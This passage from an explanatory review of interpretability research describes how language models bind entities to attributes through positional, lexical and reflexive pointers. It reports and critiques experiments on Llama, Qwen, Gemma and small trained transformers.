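Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied the conditions under which networks learn binding IDs. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in new pairings. In their account, the model looks up the ID of the entity named at the end and then retrieves the attribute with the same ID.

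Li and Webb measure the flip rate, the share of prompts on which an intervention on the ID switches the answer. It was 100% for a transformer the size of GPT-2 small. It fell to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. They conclude that diverse data leads the network to develop the mechanism, since it prevents the network from relying on token identity.

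A plain MLP with no attention heads also had a flip rate of 100% under the binding-ID intervention. A network without attention has no queries, so its tag can't be a pointer in the sense used here. A successful intervention therefore shows that a tag controls the answer, but not that an attention head matches the tag against an address.

The experiment can't separate token position from order of mention either, because every sequence has the same five positions. Both networks receive a learned vector for each position at the input, and the tag could be a copy of that vector.

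### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used the box task to get more direct evidence about order. They looked for an *ordering ID*, a tag that encodes whether an entity came first, second, third and so on. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B and recorded the residual stream at the box label in the question, such as the "Z" in "Box Z contains the". The Position Detectors in the Llama-7B circuit act at this same token, so these activations should contain the pointer before the model moves it to the final token.

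The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to 1,000 samples. In the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the context listed the boxes. The analysis did not use this order as input, so the method did not force the arrangement. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

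Dai and colleagues then asked about the first box and pushed its activation along the direction in equal steps. In one example, the question is about Box Z, which holds coffee, and the other six boxes hold a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. One to six steps produced the answers "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating the map and skipping the coat. They explain this by saying that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next. The step size, which they chose by experiment, can stretch or compress the sequence of answers, but it can't explain why the answers follow the order of the list.

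A second version resembles the mean differences of Feng and Steinhardt. Write B for the projection onto the two leading directions and x_k for the activation when the question names the k-th box. The steering vector and the intervention are

s = average of (B x_k − B x_1)

x_new = x + α Bᵀ s

where α sets the strength and Bᵀ turns the two numbers back into a full-sized vector. Steering from the first place to the fourth made the fourth object more likely, as the stepping experiment had done, and the same held for five other templates in which people sell, move or push things.

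Along this direction, a later place in the list could simply mean a later token. Dai and colleagues tested that in several ways.

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. The value along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler but strongly correlated with the order of the boxes.
- They inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first group, so that the second group's old token position now held an interjection. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object.
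- They repeated a fixed clause to put boxes with different places in the order at the same token position. The direction was still visible.

These tests also answer the objection that earlier layers might have recorded a token position in the residual stream. A recorded position would have changed with the filler, but the ordering ID didn't.

The direction seems to track order of mention more than which box holds which object. Dai and colleagues rewrote the contexts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. The ordering IDs of the previously paired objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. If the direction does track order of mention, "apple" and "Box F" match because they were the first object and the first box mentioned, and the model needn't have recorded that the apple is in the box.

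A running count of objects doesn't explain all the results. When several objects share a box, an object's count can differ from its box's count, as when the fourth object is in the second box. Objects still tended to be closer to their own box along the direction than to the other boxes, so the number may refer to the group rather than the individual object.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the model assigns the order, because they analysed activations in the question and not in the context. They also acknowledge that they didn't find the mechanism that produces the subspace or the circuit that uses it. The shared token makes it reasonable to infer that the ordering ID feeds the kind of circuit found in Llama-7B, but these experiments don't demonstrate it.

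### Adding text around the list

In Llama-7B, the output of the Position Transmitters enters the queries of the heads that fetch the object, which allows a test closer to the query. In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues altered the prompt that supplies the pointer, copied the output of the position-carrying Transmitters into a run on an ordinary seven-box prompt, and measured how often the model named a chosen target. Random guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14.

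| Change to the prompt that supplies the pointer | Place asked about there → place of the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words between object and box | fifth → fifth | 0.38 |
| Random text at the start | third → third | 0.35 |
| Extra group at the end | seventh → seventh | 0.31 |
| Extra group at the start | fifth → fourth | 0.25 |
| Extra boxes named before the right group | fourth → fourth | 0.20 |
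| Object "is not in" the box | sixth → sixth | 0.18 |
| Box named before the object | fourth → fourth | 0.16 |
| Target in the wrong group | fifth → sixth | 0.16 |

The places in the middle column come from the examples that Prakash and colleagues print for each test.

The clearest evidence against token position comes from adding random text at the start. In the printed example, the added phrase is longer than an entity group, so a pointer to a token position would land on a later group. But accuracy was 0.35, about the same as with random text after the list (0.34), which doesn't shift the groups.

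The target is defined without counting the extra group added at the start. A model that counts groups from the beginning would carry "fifth" into the other prompt and name the fifth object instead of the target, which is the fourth. The drop to 0.25 fits this prediction, but a pure count should have lowered the score further, to about the 0.16 in the last row, where the target is also one group away. Prakash and colleagues don't report how often the model named the fifth object, which would have shown whether it was counting.

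The extra boxes were empty, but naming them lowered accuracy to 0.20. The model may count box labels as well as groups, or the unusual sentence may have disrupted the count.

The score of 0.16 for the altered order of object and box may result from a shortcut unrelated to counting. In that prompt, the context includes "Box C contains the disk" and the question repeats "Box C contains the". An induction head can find "disk" from the repeated words, so the model may never form a positional pointer for the Transmitters to carry. The researchers avoided this shortcut in their main experiments by putting the object first.

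They speculate that the model numbers the pairings of box and object from the start of the text and also keeps track of what the pairing means, which would explain the effect of "is not in", but they say more work is needed to characterise the information fully. That caution is justified, because the scores are low and the tests cover only one group of heads in one model. The printed example for the test that adds a comma after each object also probably contains an error, since its target is one group too late however the groups are counted, yet the test scored 0.36.

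Together with the filler experiments on Llama2-7B, the scores make it unlikely that the pointer encodes token position. They are only weak evidence that the model counts from the start, and they don't show exactly what it counts.

### Two indices instead of one

A single number isn't enough to select the answer when each entity has several attributes. If a text gives both a birthplace and a current home for each person, knowing that the question is about the second person mentioned still leaves two cities to choose from. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extended the idea of an ordering ID to such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

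Dai and colleagues labelled each attribute with two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation, both numbered by order of introduction. Suppose a text says where Sean was born and where he lives, then gives the same facts for Jose. Jose's current city is labelled entity 2, relation 2. They fitted a linear regression that predicts both numbers from the residual stream at the attribute's token. In layer 15, between two and five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted along the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with one axis for entities and the other for relations. They call each position in the grid a cell.

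The grid affects the model's answers. When the researchers moved an attribute's activation across the plane, the model scored that attribute highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell, and the score fell smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing activations within this subspace lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

To find out how the model selects a cell, the researchers asked it questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in. They proposed that the model takes the relation number from "Perm" and the entity number from "Jose", combines them at the final token into a pointer with two coordinates, and retrieves the attribute with the same pair of numbers. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one made the original answer less likely and the one in the neighbouring cell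 more likely. Shifting the entity number at "Jose", or either number at the final token, had the corresponding effect.

The relation number seems to reflect when the text first introduced a *kind* of fact, not just the order of words within a sentence. Dai and colleagues kept the first person's facts in their original order and shuffled those of the second and third. A regression fitted on the shuffled texts still predicted the original numbers well, with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse was also true. This kind of order is more abstract than a box's place in a list.

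The code for a cell in the grid also includes some meaning along with order. In a test where some relations had similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", attributes tied to similar relations had similar representations within the subspace. A random projection showed much less of this structure.

It also varies with the subject matter. A regression fitted on one kind of text often predicted the numbers poorly on another, though adding a correction vector improved the fit. Dai and colleagues calculated a separate correction for each cell, which by itself aligns the cells of the two texts, so the improvement is weaker evidence for a common grid than it looks. By contrast, the differences between Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs carried over between several tasks without a correction.

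The texts were synthetic, although GPT-4o-mini rewrote some of them to sound more natural. On a standard dataset of real documents, the signal appeared when passages resembled the training examples. Dai and colleagues didn't trace the full circuit, so it remains unknown which heads write the two numbers at the final token and which use them in their queries. They also didn't establish how the model creates the subspace.

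## Pointers that retrieve other pointers

In the box task, a single label in the question is enough to select an entity group, but a question about a character's belief names both a character and a container, and the model has to use both to find the right drink. Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, answers such questions with two lookups in a row. The first retrieves an ordering ID, the tag that marks an entity as the first or second of its kind. The second uses that ID as a pointer to retrieve the word for the drink.

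### Bob, Carla and their drinks

In the story quoted earlier, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Suppose the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the final token is a colon. In the proposed account, the model takes five steps:

1. It assigns ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
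2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. It does the same for Bob and the bottle at "beer".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to those tokens and then to the colon. There they form a pointer, "second character, second container".
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee". The payload is the drink's own ordering ID, "second drink", which the model copies to the colon. Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
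5. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

If the question paired Carla with the bottle, the pointer would be "second character, first container", which matches neither drink, so the right answer would be "unknown". The published pseudocode covers only the two matching cases, so it doesn't show how the model produces "unknown".

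### Transplants at different layers

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues generated stories from templates and lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly. In the table, the original answer is always "coffee".

| What the transplant should change | Tokens | Layers where it works | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
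| The retrieved word | Final colon | After 56 | "tea", from the other story |
| The answer pointer | Final colon | 34 to 52 | "beer" |
| Address and payload | Both drinks | 33 to 38 | "beer" |
| The source of pointer and address | Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks held fixed | 20 to 34 | "beer" |

For the first two rows, the other story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and has new drinks. Its answer, "tea", is therefore its first drink, while the original story's answer, "coffee", is its second. When the researchers copied the stream at the colon after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both prompts. The model must therefore fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

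In the third experiment, the second story uses the same words as the original but swaps the two sentences, so that beer comes second. The researchers replaced the stream at "beer" in the original with the stream at "beer" from the swapped story, and did the same for "coffee". Each drink kept its word but received the other's ordering information. A question about Carla and her cup then led the model to "beer".

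The fourth experiment gives the best evidence that the pointer and the address come from one source. Transplanting different IDs into the characters and containers while holding the drinks fixed changed the pointer but not the address, and the model gave the other drink. When the researchers let the drinks recompute, the same transplant no longer reliably switched the answer. This is expected if the two share a source, because they then change together and still match. If the transplant had simply damaged the model or suppressed "coffee", there would be no obvious reason for its effect to depend on whether the drinks were held fixed.

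The evidence for two separate lookups is less direct. In these stories, the first character always has the first container and the first drink, so a pointer to "first character, first container" and a pointer to "first drink" both lead to "beer". The transplant at layers 34 to 52 therefore doesn't distinguish between them. The timing gives some evidence for two lookups. Swapping the ordering information at the drinks works best up to layer 38, which suggests the model has finished the first lookup by then, while the word reaches the colon only after layer 52.

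But the account doesn't explain why the effect is strongest so much earlier than the answer lookback. The drinks should still hold their own ordering IDs when that lookback takes place, so a swap at layer 45, for example, should also change the answer.

The researchers also looked for heads that might use the answer pointer by measuring how strongly each head's query weights align with the subspace that encodes the pointer. The alignment was strongest in later layers. This is weaker evidence than the path patching in Llama-7B, because a head whose weights could pick up a signal may not rely on it.

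### Other models and harder stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the interventions on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 pairs per experiment, and concluded that both models use the same mechanism. Because of limited computing power, they copied only whole residual vectors in these models and didn't look for subspaces. The replication therefore supports the order of the steps but not the claim that the ordering IDs occupy only a few directions.

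They chose these three models because each answered more than 80% of questions correctly, with and without statements about who could see whom, so the results describe models that are already good at the task. Most of the smaller models they tried did much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% without such statements and 9% with them.

The researchers also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again showed both lookbacks when the stories included no information about visibility. None of the three models consistently solved the larger stories that included this information, so nobody knows whether the mechanism extends to them.

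Another limitation is that the stories come from templates. On BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed a similar sequence, with the answer pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer word itself after layer 59, but the subspaces holding this information differed significantly from those in the template stories. The model seems to use ordering IDs the same way on both datasets but encode them in different directions. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the controlled changes that their own dataset does.

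The template stories also don't put belief in conflict with reality, even though they use the word "believe". Each container is filled once, and a character either has the right belief about it or none. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested the conflict with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found directions in the question's final token that determine whether the model reports the belief or the fact. When they copied in the belief signal from a prompt about a different object and colour, the model reported the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other prompt. This looks like part of a pointer, but they changed the residual stream and say that queries and keys still need to be tested.

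Since Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, their experiments don't show what goes wrong when a model fails. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) offers some evidence from questions about what one character thinks another believes. With four levels of nesting, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In these errors, hiding the paragraph that supports the shorter question usually affected the answer most, so the models had retrieved evidence from the story, but for the wrong perspective.

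### A pointer built from who sees whom

When a story includes a statement that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookup, the *visibility lookback*. Its pointer and address come from a tag for the relation between the two characters, so this pointer doesn't stand for a place in a list.

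They copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Copying the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, only copying both sets of tokens worked. This would be expected if the address were in the visibility sentence and the pointer in the later tokens, since the two wouldn't match if only one were changed.

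The payload's contents are less certain. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the results suggested that the payload might contain the observed character's ordering ID. They couldn't establish this with only two characters, and they present it as speculation.

### Why store an address before the question?

By labelling each drink once with an address, the model avoids having to prepare an answer to every possible question. This helps more as the story grows. Two characters and two containers allow four questions, and ten of each would allow a hundred, but the number of addresses grows only with the number of drinks.

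The belief experiments don't test this argument about why training might favour lookbacks. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, provide more direct evidence from a version of the box task where objects are added, removed or moved. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one activation vector, on the final token in CodeLlama-13B. Probes trained to identify which box each mentioned object was in scored below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question scored close to 0.9, with chance at 0.5.

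The model had apparently gathered the contents of one box without building a full inventory at that token. A failed linear probe can't rule out an inventory stored in some other form or spread over several tokens. But Tang and colleagues also found no running record of the affected boxes at the phrases that describe each change, which makes it less likely that the model updates the boxes' contents as it reads those changes.

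Tang and colleagues also found that this approach has trouble with removing objects. When an object is added, groups of heads pass along positional information much as in the Llama-7B circuit. When an object is removed, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's word globally, instead of cancelling its link to one box. They call this mechanism fragile and used it to predict errors, which they then observed. The belief stories never require such an update.

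### Following a chain of assignments

Networks don't always leave the work until the question. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on short programs. Each has 16 lines that assign a number or another variable to a variable, and a last line that asks for the value of one of them. A shortened example is:

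b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:

The network has to follow z to q, q to b and b to 8. Chains in the training programs had one to four of these steps, called hops. The programs also contained distractor chains, some of which branched off the right one, so the network couldn't succeed just by picking the number at the end of the longest chain.

Wu and colleagues found three phases in training. For the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it scored about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, where it stayed until about step 14,000. In this phase the network mainly used shortcuts that took the number from line 1 or line 2, which worked fairly well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. In the last phase, from step 34,000 to step 105,400, accuracy rose to over 99.9% on test programs. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

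To trace the final mechanism, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered program, one location at a time. In the example, the 8 moves from the first line to the "b" in the second, then to the "q" in the third, then to the "z" in the question. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 10, and heads in layer 11 move the number to the final colon.

The token to the right of each equals sign holds the name of the variable on the left in one subspace and the number in another. Replacing only the number subspace had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and replacing only the name subspace did so 87% of the time. In pointer terms, the name is an address and the number is a payload. The model can retrieve the 8 at the "q" in the third line because it stored the 8 under the name q in the second line.

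In the belief stories, the binding lookback retrieves another pointer, whereas here each hop retrieves the number itself and makes it available under a new name. These hops also happen before the question. The attention mask prevents the processing of an assignment line from depending on which variable the last line asks about, so the network presumably resolves distractor chains the same way.

Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of assigned variables' values and 9% of complete program states. This shows that no single line ending holds a full table of variables in a linearly readable form. Wu and colleagues take this to suggest that the network tracks only the information it needs. That interpretation is doubtful, because the network can't select the relevant values before the question appears, and the values could be spread over many tokens.

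The model kept the line-1 shortcut after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer is on the first line of a program with two or more hops, the number still moves straight to the final colon in an early layer. Copying activations there succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. The line-2 shortcut mattered only early in training. According to Wu and colleagues, the general mechanism overrides the line-1 shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer, though the experiments don't show what triggers the override.

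Tests on programs of unusual length support the claim that the shortcut persists. Accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

The network also did well on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. The traced route can't fully explain this result, because a number that moves one hop per layer can't make 13 hops in 12 layers. The network must either combine hops or use other cues in the longer programs.

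### What the last copying step needs

After a pointer selects a token, a head still has to copy the word. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, using 100 names and five prompt templates that mention a name and then ask for it. One template introduces a name, such as Orwell, as that of the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name.

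In one experiment, the final token had access to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers. In the second half, the most useful layers formed two groups, one around layer 20 and the other near the end. The layers between them, around layer 24, were less useful. Blocking attention to the name in windows of eight layers did the most damage in roughly the same two groups.

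So the late layers can be enough, at least for prompts where the model doesn't need the other tokens to attend to the name. The windowed experiment also blocked that attention, and He and colleagues had first excluded examples in which this block alone made the model give a wrong name or ungrammatical text.

He and colleagues cut attention from the surrounding tokens to the name but let the final token attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then referred to the right person without copying the exact word, for instance answering "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five templates, it frequently gave a wrong name or no name at all.

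In those two templates, the final token's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its original strength, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. The information needed to identify the person was therefore still available at the name, and the surrounding tokens had been helping the final token attend to it. Letting those tokens attend to the name in just two layers, such as 5 and 6, brought back many of the exact answers.

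This help is similar to what a pointer provides, but the study doesn't show that it encodes a position. None of the templates makes the model choose between two people's names. Even the template with a list puts the name among things like an apple and a flute.

The surrounding tokens rarely contain a usable copy of the name. When He and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the name itself, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced noticeably more correct answers, though most were still wrong. A wrong profession didn't help, and "a human" made almost no difference.

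## When position is not enough: pointers by word identity and to the answer itself

Most of the evidence for positional pointers comes from lists of two to seven entity groups. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that in lists of twenty groups, the positional pointer still controls the answer near both ends, but much less so in the middle. They argue that models combine the positional pointer with two others, one that identifies the word named in the question and one that identifies the answer token itself.

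### Three pointers that give different answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe each kind of retrieval with a small causal model, a procedure with one intermediate variable that an experimenter can change. Suppose a prompt contains a list of what four people love and the question "What does Tim love?"

- The *positional mechanism* stores the number of Tim's group and returns the item in the group with that number.
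- The *lexical mechanism* stores the word "Tim" and returns the item in the group that contains it.
- The *reflexive mechanism* stores a pointer to the answer token and returns that token if it appears in the context.

On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that pull them apart:

| Prompt | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | The question asks about | Normal answer |
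|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

They copied the residual stream at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the copied vector encodes "second group", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it points to the token "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copying has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

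Earlier tests could often detect a positional pointer but not measure how much the model also relied on words. In the third-answer example from the Llama-7B work, the two prompts share no objects or box labels, so a pointer to a word in one prompt has nothing to match in the other. The belief stories were a fairer test because both had the same characters and containers. Position mattered more than words in those stories, but the lists had only two items.

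### What an earlier token can't contain

A lexical pointer works only if the token that holds the answer also has a matching address. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy "Tim" forward to "tea", so a head that queries for a token marked "Tim" will attend to "tea". But when the question is "Who loves tea?", no head can attend to "Tim" by querying for a token marked "tea", because the attention mask prevents the representation at "Tim" from depending on later words.

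The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem with two lookups. The token "Tim" has an address that identifies "Tim" itself, and the model copies this address forward to "tea" while reading the group. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the copy from the earlier "tea" and moves it to the final token, where it acts as a pointer that matches "Tim".

The same argument applies to "the apple is in Box F". If the question asks which box the apple is in, the answer "F" comes after "apple", so the stream at "F" can hold the word "apple" as an address. If the prompt instead ends "Box F contains the", as in the Llama-7B experiments, the answer is "apple". The stream at "apple" cannot hold the label "F", which comes later, so only a positional or reflexive pointer can select that token.

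The same attention heads could carry both pointers. The Position Detectors act at the "F" in the question and attend to the "F" in the list, which is where a reflexive pointer to "apple" would be stored. Copying the Detectors' output mostly transferred a position, but the effect was partial. The tests couldn't have revealed a reflexive pointer, because the object test's target word did not appear in the first prompt.

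Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this route by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and to the token right after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%, but blocking attention to the other members of the group had no effect. The model therefore has to fetch something from the earlier mention of the word.

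When the answer was the box label and came last, blocking attention from the word in the question to every entity token, in all layers, left accuracy at 90%. We would expect this from a lexical pointer, since the word in the question is already the thing to look for. The result also suggests that the model can answer most of these questions without a positional pointer, unless it computes the position at the final token in some other way.

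In both cases the information reached the final token through the word in the question. Blocking the final token's attention to that word in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%, and also blocking its attention to the next token lowered accuracy to 8%. The Position Transmitters in Llama-7B also read from there.

### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself

The reflexive prediction in the example, "pie", is also the answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the model had already retrieved "pie" before the researchers copied the vector, it would output "pie" even without a reflexive pointer.

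To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that its answer was missing from the original prompt. In their illustration, Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, but cod is not in the original list. The model should output "cod" if the vector holds the answer itself, whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the original prompt.

They ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with questions whose answer comes first in its group. When they copied the vector at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't give the missing word. When they copied it one layer later, it did. This second result makes it unlikely that the model is unable to output words that aren't in its context. In another experiment, they left the word in the original prompt but stopped the final token from attending to it. Again the model couldn't produce the word from the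 earlier layer's vector, but always produced it from the next layer's.

The contents of the reflexive pointer are less clear. It finds "pie" in a list where pie is in a different position and belongs to a different person, so it must somehow identify the word. Yet it isn't enough to make the model output the word. It may encode the word's identity in a form that keys can match but the output layer can't decode.

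Gur-Arieh and colleagues also removed the word that a lexical pointer would match, by replacing "Ann" in the counterfactual with a name absent from the original. Whichever word was missing, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were spread around the indicated position.

### Lists of twenty groups

The main experiments cover nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, about objects in boxes and about musicians, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more. Each list had 20 groups, and each of the three pointers could point to any of them.

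When the positional pointer indicated the first or last group, the model usually named the item there. For groups in the middle of the list, it did so only about 20% of the time. Many of the remaining answers were the items that the lexical or reflexive mechanism predicted. Others matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but clustered around the group that the positional pointer indicated, becoming rarer with distance. For example, a pointer to the tenth group might produce the ninth or eleventh item.

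Which of the other two pointers took over depended on where the answer stood within its group. The reflexive pointer mattered most when the answer came first, and the lexical pointer mattered most when it came last. The model used both when the answer was the second of three items. This is consistent with the attention mask, which lets a middle item hold information about the word before it but not the word after it.

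The researchers varied the number of groups from 3 to 20. Because longer lists also make longer prompts, they did a separate run in which they padded the shorter lists with filler until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. Padding changed the results only slightly, so the positional pointer weakened in the middle of the list mainly because there were more groups, rather than more tokens. Similarly, a linear classifier could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations, but it confused the middle groups with each other, especially in longer lists.

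The 20% figure comes from prompts in which the pointers disagree, so it doesn't measure how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently named the item both pointers indicated.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group a score. Number the groups from 1 to n, and let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The score of group i is

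Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here N is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on the group that the positional pointer indicates. The other two terms are *one-hot*. Each adds its weight to a single group and nothing to the rest, because 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width of the bell depends on the place in the list:

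σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 numbers to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, the positional weight and the three numbers that set the width.

A made-up example with five groups shows why the bell's width, σ, matters. Suppose the positional pointer indicates group 3 with weight 10, the lexical pointer indicates group 5 with weight 3, and the reflexive pointer indicates group 1 with weight 1. If σ is 1, the bell adds 3.99 to group 3, 2.42 to each of its neighbours and 0.54 to groups 1 and 5. Group 5 has a total of 3.54, which is less than group 3's 3.99. If σ is 2, the bell adds 1.99 to group 3 and 1.21 to group 5, so group 5 has the highest total, 4.21.

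| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bell (σ = 1), pointers disagree | 0.04 | 0.10 | **0.47** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wide bell (σ = 2), pointers disagree | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | **0.71** |
| Wide bell, positional pointer only | 0.13 | 0.23 | **0.29** | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Wide bell, all three indicate group 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.96** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

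An imprecise positional pointer often leads the model to a neighbour of the right group when used alone, but the imprecision does almost no harm when the other pointers agree with it.

To fit the real weights, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indicated groups and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. Their measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B on the music task:

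| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position is one-hot | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One-hot position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
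| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95. One-hot position, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, below the uniform guess at 0.50. Removing the lexical term makes almost no difference when the answer comes first, where the mask rules out a lexical address, and removing the reflexive term makes little difference when the answer comes last.

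The comparison is harsher on the prevailing view than it needs to be. One-hot position gives no probability to the neighbouring groups, where many answers fall, and the measure penalises that heavily. Position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84 when the probability is spread in a bell curve. In Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, this version scores between 0.78 and 0.86, while one-hot position is again about as good as a uniform guess. Much of the failure therefore comes from assuming that the pointer is exact, and less from leaving out the words.

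The bell curve may describe a pointer that is blurred in every prompt, or one that is sharp in each prompt but sometimes lands a group or two away. Both would give similar averages over 150 runs, so a good fit doesn't show which is true.

### Filler text between the groups

Lists of bare entity groups are unusual, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", that give the model nothing to track. They inserted up to 500 tokens of this filler between consecutive groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens in the longest prompts.

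In Gemma 2 2B on the box task, the mixture changed little until the prompts were about ten times their original length. With more filler, the lexical pointer weakened, and the shares of answers that matched the positional pointer or landed near the place it indicated rose slightly. But the positional pointer became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, while more remained for the second half.

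The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The lexical pointer weakens when the positional pointer is too noisy to replace it. They tested this on one small model, using filler text that gave it nothing to track. Real documents contain many competing names and facts, which could disturb the pointers in other ways.

Varying the wording of the groups, however, did not change the mixture in Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-7B. The wording of each group was chosen at random from 12 phrasings, such as "was left in" or "ended up in" for the boxes.

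### Order and identity inside the query and key

Copying a whole residual vector doesn't show whether a head matches the copied information against a key. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied the match directly. They looked for the directions in which queries and keys line up because of order, and those in which they line up because of a word.

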